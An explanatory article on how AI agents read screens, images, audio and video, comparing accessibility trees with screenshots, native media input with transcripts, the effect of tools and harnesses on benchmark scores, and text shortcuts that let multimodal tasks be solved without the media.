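An accessibility tree can be much shorter than the code of a web page. In one example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a field for entering a weight takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of a tree. But *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the raw tree of a whole desktop could contain millions of tokens, and that the elements at the ends of its branches alone could take tens of thousands.

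Screenshots can use fewer input tokens than text. According to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), the screenshot-based system Aguvis used 1,196 input tokens per step, compared with roughly 4,000 to 6,000 for agents that read text.

Trees also depend on developers to name icons and other elements without visible text. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 1.46 million Android elements that needed such a name, from a 2024 dataset used to train and test phone agents. About 43% had none. For input controls, such as text fields and switches, the share was 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text inside an empty field counts as a name.

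These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers couldn't separate decorative images, which need no description, from meaningful ones. The figures also cover only Android apps. But tests of agents may understate the problem. Among tappable icons without text, those that people used in the dataset's recorded tasks were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than the others on the same screens. An agent that does well on those tasks could have more trouble with the rest of the app.

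Some content hardly appears in trees. *Tactile* lists custom drawing areas, remote desktops and the timelines of media editors among the cases that may require vision. A tree can also omit what an agent has typed into an ordinary text field. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that typed "Square" into a field in the image editor GIMP. The updated tree didn't include the new value, so the agent took a screenshot, saw that the word was there, and went back to the tree to press OK.

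An agent can also fail on the same screen for different reasons depending on whether it gets a screenshot or an accessibility tree. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a flight-booking page with a privacy dialog on top. With the screenshot, the agent recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. With the tree, it tried to use the booking form behind the dialog, because the tree listed elements from both without showing which was in front. It completed the dialog only when given a shorter tree that listed the dialog separately.

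### Input formats in the original OSWorld

Xie and colleagues made the best-known early comparison of screen formats. They ran agents on OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks with up to 15 steps each and four kinds of input: a filtered accessibility tree, a screenshot, both together, and a screenshot with numbered marks over the elements plus their text labels. These are the success rates:

| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Numbered marks |
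|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (tree) and GPT-4V (others) | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini Pro (tree) and Gemini Pro Vision (others) | 2.37% | 5.80% | 3.48% | 1.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

No single format was best for all of these models, which are now obsolete. GPT-4o did more than twice as well with the tree as with screenshots, and adding screenshots to the tree didn't help. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two formats differed by only about two tasks.

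The tree gave the position of every element, so an agent could find a button by name and calculate where to click. An agent with only a screenshot had to estimate the position from pixels. Inaccurate clicks were common in the failures that Xie and colleagues sampled, so much of the tree's advantage probably came from the positions it gave.

Numbered marks helped only some models, although they should have solved the same problem. Xie and colleagues suspect that the marks cluttered screens with many elements, such as spreadsheets, where every cell can get its own number. Some tasks also require clicking at an exact point inside an element, which a mark can't specify.

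Despite the low scores, Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to become the best choice in the long run. Screenshots work with any software and don't require a tree, which may be missing, incomplete or very long.

### Newer comparisons of screen formats

Smaller models can still do much better with text. Takeshita and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 OSWorld tasks. It completed 7.0% with screenshots, 15.6% with an ordinary accessibility tree and 20.7% with their compressed tree, which used 22% as many tokens as the ordinary one. The agent had 15 steps, and a task counted as completed if either of two attempts succeeded. Compressing the tree added 5.1 points, more than half of the 8.6 points gained by switching from screenshots to the ordinary tree.

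The screenshot result is surprisingly low, though. Yutori, a company that makes computer-use agents, keeps a copy of the official results. Its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a related model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, at 41.6% from screenshots with 100 steps. The step limit explains part of this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 62.9% with 100 steps and 42.9% with 15. But that is still about two-thirds of its 100-step score, so something else in the set-up, such as how the harness interpreted click positions, may also have lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score.

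Wang and colleagues ran a more careful test with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Their harness offers code and command-line tools, an accessibility tree that the agent can also use to operate controls, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard actions. They removed one set of tools at a time and ran each version three times on 361 OSWorld tasks. Scores are averages that can include partial credit:

| Available besides code tools | Average score | Lowest and highest run | Steps per task |
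|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and screenshots | 65.6% | 65.0% and 66.2% | 28.6 |
| Tree only | 66.1% | 64.7% and 67.9% | 32.2 |
| Screenshots only | 62.8% | 62.3% and 63.5% | 33.3 |

Every run with the tree scored higher than every run without it, so the advantage of about three points is probably real for these tasks. Removing screenshots made no clear difference to the score, but the agent needed 12% more steps without them.

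In this test, the screenshot score was 95% of the tree score, compared with 44% for GPT-4o in 2024. The code tools may explain some of that improvement, because an agent that can edit a file with a command doesn't need to see or click anything. The 2024 agents had only mouse and keyboard actions.

The result might also differ for another model. When using the desktop tools, GPT-5.4 chose the tree 80% of the time, Grok 4.7 68%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 51% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 6%. Removing the tree would probably affect Claude Opus 5.5 much less, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

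Wang and colleagues compared their harness with CUA Driver, an existing harness that also offers code tools, a tree and screenshots. GPT-5.4 scored 62.3% with CUA Driver, slightly less than with the new harness without a tree. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 54.7% with CUA Driver and 67.6% with the new harness. CUA Driver normally sends the tree and a screenshot together. The new harness sends a shortened tree, lets the agent perform several actions at once, and reports what changed. This saved steps, which mattered most for Gemini 3.8 Flash because it reached the 100-step limit on 148 tasks with CUA Driver and 93 with the new harness. Scores can therefore differ more between two harnesses that offer the same formats than between two formats within one harness.

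### OSWorld's current scores

Most of the leading entries on the official OSWorld leaderboard don't use the accessibility tree. In July 2025, the benchmark's developers replaced the original with OSWorld-Verified, which fixes faulty tasks that users had reported, according to XLANG's *OSWorld* page. By 7 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only screenshots. Intelligence Indeed Agent, which can also write code but doesn't receive the tree, had the highest score, 90.2%.

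Of the entries above 40%, only AutoGLM-OS-9B used the tree. It scored 47.3% with 50 steps, and a version from the following month scored 48.0% without the tree. The developers may have improved the model in other ways, so this doesn't show that removing the tree helped, but the newer version evidently didn't need it.

The leaderboard shows what developers choose, not what works best. A developer who wants one agent for every application may reasonably avoid trees even if they would add a few points on OSWorld. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents across desktop, phone and web applications, also uses screenshots alone for its main results because they are available everywhere, and keeps the tree for debugging and side experiments. Combining screenshots with the tree can still help weaker models. *ScienceBoard* (2025), a test of agents on scientific software, offers the combination especially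 for models that have trouble locating things on the screen.

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on the harder OSWorld 2.0 in early September, with 77.9%, and GPT-6 Astra second, with 72.6%. Both scores include partial credit, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on only a subset of the tasks. They ran it on all the tasks with their own harness, and it scored 72.4% with partial credit and fully completed 32.4% of the tasks.

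Wang and colleagues also raised Claude Opus 5's full completion rate to 35.2%, from 31.4% in its official run with the standard screenshot-based method. The difference is about four tasks out of 108, which could easily be chance, and their harness also added code tools.

The ranking of formats has therefore changed less than the leaderboard suggests. Agents using screenshots now get some of the highest scores, which they didn't in 2024. But in both of the newer direct comparisons, agents did better with the tree, by a lot for a small model with few steps and by about three points for GPT-5.4. Neither comparison includes the strongest current models, which may no longer benefit from the tree.

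### Audio and video tasks in WebArena-Pro

WebArena-Pro, from November 2026, extends the comparison to sound and video. Its 20 websites are modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify and YouTube, and 96 of its 300 tasks require more than one website. In one task, the agent has to find a rock song suitable for someone going through a breakup and recommend it to a colleague in a message.

Kerboua and colleagues compare scores on the 221 text and vision tasks with scores on the 79 audio and video tasks. The first group includes pictures, so this doesn't compare text with everything else.

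They tested four harnesses. The simplest, GenericAgent, combines the tree with marked screenshots. The other three are the coding agents OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code, which control the browser through a set of tools and can also run commands, edit files and start helper agents. All the coding agents convert media with the transcription and frame-extraction tools, as does GenericAgent with most models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro in GenericAgent received audio and video natively in the main results:

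| Harness | Model | Text and vision | Audio and video | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.0% | 5.1% | −0.1 |
| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.9% | 19.0% | −8.1 |
| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.8 27B | 12.2% | 25.3% | −13.1 |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 26B | 24.0% | 17.7% | 6.3 |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 31B | 29.9% | 31.6% | −1.7 |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 26.6% | −4.0 |
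| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro (native) | 26.2% | 41.8% | −15.6 |
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 31.6% | −8.5 |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 49.4% | −1.9 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 63.3% | 53.2% | 10.1 |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.3% | 57.0% | 7.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.3% | 57.0% | 7.3 |

In GenericAgent, seven of the eight models did better on audio and video tasks, although the difference was negligible for the weakest model. Four of the five coding-agent set-ups did worse on these tasks. These numbers are too small to show that better agents have a problem with audio and video.

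For Codex and Claude Code, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.643 × 0.357 / 221 + 0.570 × 0.430 / 79) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 7.3 ± 12.6 points, which runs from about −5 to +20. These agents could be much worse at audio and video tasks, or slightly better. To distinguish a 7.3-point difference from zero, the benchmark would need about 340 tasks of each kind.

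The same calculation for all 13 set-ups gives only two intervals that exclude zero, for Qwen 3.8 27B and for Gemini 3.1 Pro with native input, both of which did better on audio and video. The agreement among four of the coding-agent set-ups is weaker evidence than it appears, because all four attempted the same tasks. If the 79 audio and video tasks happen to include harder ones, every agent will score lower.

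Kerboua and colleagues suggest that GenericAgent's better results on audio and video may come partly from the tools, which turn media into text and pictures that the models can already handle. The step limit could be another reason. In their analysis, 52% of GenericAgent's failed runs reached the 50-step limit, compared with 15% for the coding agents. A question about one video may take only four steps, as the soldering question did, while updating records on several websites can take dozens. A harness that often runs out of steps would then do relatively well on media tasks without being especially good at understanding media.

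In the logs, all five coding-agent set-ups requested text snapshots of web pages more often than screenshots, about 4 times as often for Claude Code and more than 50 times as often for OpenCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also requested transcripts about two to seven times as often as frames. The best agents on these websites therefore read mostly text, whereas the best desktop agents mostly use screenshots.

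An agent can convert a video successfully and still answer incorrectly. When asked how many times a rapper appears holding a Sprite, OpenCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted frames 12 times and answered 11, but the correct answer was 9. Appearances can be hard to count from still frames because two frames showing the Sprite may come from one appearance or two.

### Native input compared with transcripts and frames

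To find out how much access to the media matters, Kerboua and colleagues ran the 79 audio and video tasks with different tools. They then focused on 43 tasks that an agent shouldn't be able to solve from titles, thumbnails or other page information. They chose this subset after building the benchmark, by checking the pages and grading criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and the other two models in GenericAgent:

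| Success on the 43 tasks | No media tools | Transcripts and frames | Native audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.0% | 16.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.0% | 48.8% | Not tested |

Access to the media matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 13 tasks with transcripts and frames but only one without tools, which Kerboua and colleagues attribute to a lucky guess.

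Native input raised this to 15 tasks, two more. If the two set-ups gave different results on only those two tasks, both would favour the same set-up half the time by chance. If they differed on more tasks, with some in each direction, the evidence for native input would be even weaker. On all 79 tasks, native input led by 33 successes to 30. These results don't establish that native input is better, though it could still have a useful advantage.

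Combining audio and video tasks hides a large difference between them:

| Tasks completed | 20 audio tasks | 23 video tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, transcripts and frames | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, native | 2 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, transcripts and frames | 3 | 18 |

The audio tasks come from an imitation music service, where a transcript may contain a song's lyrics but not its instruments, melody or mood. Passing audio directly should help most with such tasks, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only one more this way than with transcripts. The results don't show whether the model has trouble interpreting music or the tasks are hard in other ways, such as requiring the agent to check many songs and build a playlist.

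Claude Opus 5.5 completed 21 of these tasks using transcripts and frames, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 15 using native input. An agent that can't process audio or video directly can therefore do better than one that can, if its model or harness is stronger in other ways.

### Separating the model from the harness

Kerboua and colleagues caution against attributing differences in score to the model or the harness alone, and the same caution applies to equal scores. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 62.3% overall, but one model could be stronger and have a less suitable harness. A full run cost $166 with Codex and $386 with Claude Code.

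Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the only direct comparison between harnesses, since it ran in both GenericAgent and OpenCode. These are its scores on all 300 tasks:

| Harness | How it received audio and video | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | Transcripts and frames | 29.3% |
| GenericAgent | Native | 30.3% |
| OpenCode | Transcripts and frames | 48.0% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the choice of harness mattered much more than the choice between conversion and native input. Switching to OpenCode raised its score by almost 19 points, compared with 1 point for switching to native input. Even on the 79 audio and video tasks, the model did better in OpenCode with converted media (49.4%) than in GenericAgent with native media (41.8%).

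The comparison doesn't show which part of OpenCode helped, because OpenCode gave the model a command line, file tools, text search within pages and helper agents, and also changed how the model observed each page.

A cleaner experiment would run each model in each harness several times, with native input switched on and off. Models that don't accept audio or video could be tested only with converted input. For the others, the results would show whether native input helps more in a good harness than it did in GenericAgent, where many runs ended at the step limit.

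## Image-inspection tools and what a score says about the model

An agent that can run code can crop, enlarge or measure an image and look again before answering. In one 2026 test, this more than doubled the scores of four leading models, so a low score on images may come from a lack of tools rather than a weak model. But tools don't always help, and some agents call them without learning anything new about the image.

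### How an agent inspects an image

Enlarging a picture helps because an image encoder uses the same number of values to represent every patch. A letter 7 pixels high fills half the height of a 14-pixel patch. If an agent enlarges the picture to four times its original height and width, the letter is 28 pixels high and spans at least two patches. The encoder then uses more values to represent the letter, although enlarging the picture adds no information.

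These lines of Python cut out a region of 220 by 160 pixels and enlarge it six times:

```
picture = Image.open("gel.jpg")
part = picture.crop((150, 120, 370, 280))
part.resize((1320, 960)).save("closer.png")
```

Raising an image's contrast helps an agent see faint marks, because it stretches a narrow range of greys towards black and white. The agent can also use code to measure the image. The code reads the pixel values directly, so the result doesn't depend on the model's image encoder, although the agent still has to choose what to measure.

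*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a set of 161 questions about laboratory images, has an example of where measurement can help. In one question, models had to rank protein bands by intensity. Four of ten models ranked two bands as equal, but measuring them shows that one is 5% more intense.

### Three attempts at a protein gel

In VIALS-AA, Artificial Analysis gives agents the same 161 questions, along with tools for running code and viewing images. One question shows a gel, a sheet that separates proteins by mass, and asks for the mass range of spot 22. The gel's scale is in kilodaltons (kDa), and the correct answer is 40–50 kDa.

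GPT-6 Astra solved it in six turns, with one enlargement and no measurements. The original picture is only 412 by 409 pixels.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It enlarged the picture, cropped the area around the spot, raised the contrast and found the positions of the marker bands, whose masses are known. It then estimated the mass at several heights by interpolation. If two markers have masses M₁ and M₂ at heights y₁ and y₂, the mass M at height y follows from

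log M = log M₁ + (log M₂ − log M₁) × (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁)

The formula uses logarithms because the distance a protein travels through a gel depends roughly on the logarithm of its mass. The agent's results were:

| Point in the picture | Height (pixels from the top) | Estimated mass |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed number "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa |
| Centre of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa |
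| Lower edge of the spot | 174.0 | 48.1 kDa |

At this scale, the centre of the spot is only about four pixels below the 50 kDa level, which leaves little room for error.

Grok 4.7 used 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, with grids, reference lines and labelled pixels, but wrongly answered 50–70 kDa. In its last picture, it circled the printed number and the tip of the arrow instead of the spot. Artificial Analysis infers that the agent based its answer on the label. More measurements couldn't correct the answer because the agent was measuring the wrong part of the image.

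The overall results also show that more inspection isn't always better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 64%. It answered 103 of the 161 questions correctly in all three runs, two more than GPT-6 Astra.

### Inspecting an image without native vision

A model without native vision can still use code to inspect an image file. It can run a text-recognition program, find the edges of shapes or print the colours of individual pixels. It then has to infer what the picture shows from the words and numbers the code returns.

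*What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) gives an example, although the model it tested, GPT-6 Astra, has native vision. Eam and Skye saved a picture of a playing card as a text file of colour values, without the picture's width or height. The model could read the file but couldn't use any other tools. It correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, "probably the Jack of Spades". It also recognised a version that was 94 pixels wide, so it hadn't simply assumed a round number for the width.

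This is a very inefficient way to process an image. The first version was 100 by 150 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 45,000 numbers. An encoder with 14-pixel patches would need fewer than 100 patches. The card also came from Wikipedia, so the model may have seen the same picture many times in training. Recognising a famous picture is much easier than finding a faint spot on an unfamiliar gel.

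### The same models with and without tools

Lau, Udumulla and colleagues tested models on the original VIALS in two ways. In the direct test, a model received the image and question and answered in a single response. In the other, it worked as an agent that could run code on the image, with no internet access. These are average scores over three runs, so they aren't comparable with the stricter VIALS-AA scores:

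| Model | Harness for the tool test | Direct | With tools | Tokens compared with direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | 182 times |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
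| Grok 4.6 | OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

Apart from GLM-4.6V, the models scored within 6 points of each other in the direct test but up to 30 points apart with tools. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place without tools but scored well below Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 with them. The direct test is therefore a poor guide to which model would do best as an agent.

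Lau, Udumulla and colleagues conclude that the models often have the necessary scientific knowledge but can't apply it to what they see in one look. The agents had no internet access and so couldn't look up any biology, which supports this conclusion. But they also had far more opportunity to think. The researchers didn't test the models with the same extra tokens but no tools, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from seeing the image better.

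Models also have to decide when to inspect an image again. In a separate version of the direct test, the researchers asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For every model, answers rated 4 or 5 were right at most 30% of the time. An agent that inspects an image only when its confidence is low would therefore leave many mistakes uncorrected.

### Do the tools cause the gains?

A correct answer after tool use doesn't show that the tool helped. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to say what material a glove in a photograph was made of. The agent wrote and ran some code and answered correctly, but the code only displayed the original photograph again. Another model gave the right answer without any tools.

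To find out how common this is, the researchers tested two open models trained to work on images with code, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. They used 15 benchmarks of photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics, and compared each agent with two controls:

- The tool-free agent is the same model with an instruction to reason in text and not write code.
- The text reasoner is a separate model that the researchers trained on similar material, without any examples of tool use. It still sees the image but does all its reasoning in words.

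Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% were also solved by at least one control. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. By this measure, only 6.8% of DeepEyesV2's successes and 4.0% of Thyme's needed tools.

Those shares depend on the choice of controls. The results for individual benchmarks imply that the tool-free agent alone missed about 15% of DeepEyesV2's successes and 9% of Thyme's. Some of these differences are due to chance.

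The figure for Thyme is also less informative than it looks. Thyme called a tool on only 804 problems but solved nearly 17,000, so at least 95% of its successes involved no tool call at all. A better test is to look only at the problems on which each agent did call a tool, and compare it with its tool-free version:

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
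| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Tools were associated with about as many new mistakes as new successes, so their overall effect was close to zero, but the effect varied by benchmark. On TreeBench, which tests detailed perception of photographs, DeepEyesV2 scored 41.5% with tools and 33.1% without. On the mathematics benchmark WeMath, it scored 37.8% with tools and 43.1% without.

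Even a real gain may not come from what the tool returns. In another test, Guo, Yu and colleagues kept the agent's tool calls but replaced the results with blanks. DeepEyesV2 still scored 39.0% on TreeBench, keeping about 70% of its advantage over the tool-free version. Writing the code for a tool call may help the model plan its answer. Alternatively, forbidding code may confuse a model that has learned to use it, which would make the tool-free score too low.

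These results are compatible with the large gains on VIALS, because the agents worked very differently. DeepEyesV2 wrote barely more with tools (an average of 445 tokens per problem) than without them (413). The VIALS agents used at least ten times as many tokens with tools, most of them were much stronger models, and many of their questions required exact counts or measurements. Blanking the tool results on VIALS would help show how much its agents rely on the information in the crops and measurements.

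### CORE-Bench with a different harness

Tools are only one part of a harness, and changing the whole harness can have an even less predictable effect. The best-known example is CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing scientific papers in which GPT-4o did worse on figures than on written results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran many models in CORE-Agent, a harness that made it easy to swap models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hardest level.

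Within about a week of that result, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the same model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked the new runs and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025). These scores all use the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
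| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the four in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's 9-point drop is a difference of four tasks and could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The team then checked the failures by hand and found that the grader had rejected correct answers. Some differed from the expected result only by tiny rounding errors, while others followed a reasonable interpretation of an unclear question. The team accepted these answers and removed a task whose data was no longer online. These changes raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95%.

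The change of harness accounts for 36 points of the roughly 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, and regrading accounts for the other 17. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because CORE-Agent's 42% uses the old grading and might also have risen if regraded.

The HAL team doesn't know why Claude Code helped so much. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in that harness, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

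It is also unknown whether the agent got better at reading figures. *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's leaderboard, says that tasks require reading both written output and figures, but gives only one overall score for each agent. To score 95%, the agent must be able to handle most of the figures it needs, but its earlier failures may not have come from misreading figures, since an agent that can't install a paper's software never reaches them. Some entries also use a second model to process images, as the original agents did, so a separate figure score for them would partly measure that model.

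### From a low score to a weak model

When an agent does badly on a multimodal benchmark, people often conclude that its model is weak at using images, audio or video. That conclusion depends on several premises:

1. The harness gave the model adequate access to the input.
2. The researchers put as much effort into getting good results from this input as they did for text.
3. The task needed the input, and the agent failed because it didn't use the input well.

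How much access to an image a model needs for a fair test depends on the claim being tested. The direct VIALS test fairly supports the claim that Claude Opus 5 can't interpret most of these pictures in one look. But the same model answers nearly two-thirds of the questions when it can crop and measure the pictures, so the direct test is inadequate evidence that it can't interpret them at all.

The second premise concerns elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. Suppose researchers spend a month improving a harness for text tasks, which raises an agent's score from 70% to 85%. They then run the image version once and get 60%, a modality gap of 25 points. A month of work on the image version might have raised its score to 75% and reduced the gap to 10 points. In that case, 15 points of the measured gap come from unequal effort.

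Identical action limits don't guarantee that image and text tasks elicit a model's abilities equally well either, because inspecting a picture often takes more actions than searching text. One way to check is to raise both limits until neither score improves, then compare the scores.

The third premise fails if the answer is available in the accompanying text, or if the agent fails at another step. A failed software installation in CORE-Bench, for example, doesn't show how well a model reads figures. The grading also has to be right. Without the regrading, the HAL team would have counted several of Claude Opus 4.5's correct answers as failures.

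Interpreting a high score requires fewer assumptions about the harness than interpreting a low one. If an agent solves a task that requires an image, and the grading is sound, the model can do that task, at least with the tools it was given. A low score shows only that this combination of model, harness and budget didn't succeed. It is stronger evidence that the model is weak if several good harnesses produce the same result.

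### A common harness or each model's best one

Researchers can run every model in one common harness or use the harness that suits each model best. These choices answer different questions:

| Question | Suitable set-up |
|---|---|
| How do models compare with the same equipment? | One common harness |
| Which company's agent works best for a customer? | Each company's own harness |
| What could this model do if better equipped? | The best of several harnesses, with a generous budget |

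Artificial Analysis takes the first approach, running models in its Stirrup harness for both VIALS-AA and MKA, a benchmark of office work with visual files. Differences in tools therefore can't explain why one model beats another. But the same tools may suit one model better than another, as the CORE-Bench results suggest.

Results on the original VIALS show how much the harness can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.4 points below Grok 4.6 when both ran in OpenCode. In OpenAI's own Codex, it scored 3.3 points above Grok 4.6's OpenCode result, the only one the researchers had for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol also used about three and a half times as many tokens in Codex, so its better score may come partly from greater effort. A developer's own harness isn't always better, since Claude Opus 5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode.

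Testing each model in its best harness is closer to how customers use it, but makes differences between models harder to interpret, because a company with more engineers may simply have built a better harness. The HAL team points out that developers also have an advantage because they can train their models to work with their own software. It therefore wants companies to say which harness they used whenever they publish a score.

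An evaluator needs the third approach when deciding whether a model could do something, for example because the ability might be dangerous. A model's score on a common harness can be far below what it will achieve once someone improves the software around it. On CORE-Bench, one outside researcher nearly doubled a published score using an existing harness.

*VISTA*, the harness for games with unknown rules, produced an even larger change. It stores every earlier screen unaltered and lets the model retrieve any of them. With it, Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently an agent plays compared with people, rose from 40.68 to 100. The agent completed all 25 public games with 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. The harness might do less well on new games, since these are public. Still, an evaluator who saw only the first score would have greatly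 underestimated the model.

The choice of score also affects how models compare. In VIALS-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three runs, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45% of the tasks in all three runs and GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. The two models are nearly equal for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve a task at all, especially if a user could check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

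Testing many harnesses and reporting the best result also biases the score upward. If four harnesses are equally good and chance typically moves each score up or down by 5 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. An evaluator can correct for this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another. HAL has a suitable second set for CORE-Bench, made from different papers, which it kept private until agents passed 80% on the first.

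Even the best harness found so far gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. An evaluator can get some idea of how much more the model can do by increasing the budget and adding tools in stages. If the score is still rising at the last stage, the model can probably do more than the test has shown. A flat score is more reassuring, but a different harness might still reveal abilities that more turns in the original one would not.

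## Multimodal tasks that can be solved without the image or sound

Some multimodal benchmark tasks have text shortcuts, which let an agent solve them without using the image or sound. Leading models keep much of their score on some visual benchmarks when researchers remove the images, and agents can do many screen-based tasks by typing commands. A high multimodal score can therefore hide a gap between how well an agent handles text and how well it handles images or sound.

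### Where shortcuts come from

*MMGist* (2026) traces shortcuts in visual benchmarks to two main sources: the wording of a question or its options gives the answer away, or the model already knows the answer. With the images removed, models still answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

File names and titles can also give agents the answer. The name `march_sales_470.png` contains the figure shown in the chart, and a video's title may include the winner of the match. In WebArena-Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't open audio or video but still completed a few tasks that were supposed to need them. When agents use commands instead of clicks, they can change a file without looking at the screen.

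### How shortcuts hide a gap

Suppose a model answers a share T of questions correctly from text and a share V from images when it really needs the image. If a share s of the "visual" questions have text shortcuts, and the model does as well on those as on ordinary text questions, its measured visual score is

M = sT + (1 − s)V

and the measured gap is

T − M = (1 − s)(T − V)

If 40% of the questions have shortcuts, the benchmark shows only 60% of the true gap. Here are two imaginary models on such a benchmark:

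| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | 95% | 70% |
| Score when the image is necessary | 50% | 60% |
| Measured visual score | 68% | 64% |
| True gap | 45 points | 10 points |
| Measured gap | 27 points | 6 points |

Model A gets the higher visual score even though Model B is better at using images.

### Visual questions without the images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks. They left out the images and video frames without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the scores they got with the images, and medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable to being solved this way.

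Some of those answers were lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score expected from guessing:

corrected retained share = (score without image − chance) / (score with image − chance)

MicroVQA, one of the six benchmarks, has 1,042 questions about microscope images. With five options per question, chance is 20%. The counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three of the models imply these shares:

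| Model | With images | Without images | Retained share | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The first two models could apparently get more than half of their above-chance score from text. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest of the three with images, relied on images much more. It gained about 37 points from them, which conflicts with the study's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. The counts come from a later step in the study, so they may reflect a different run.

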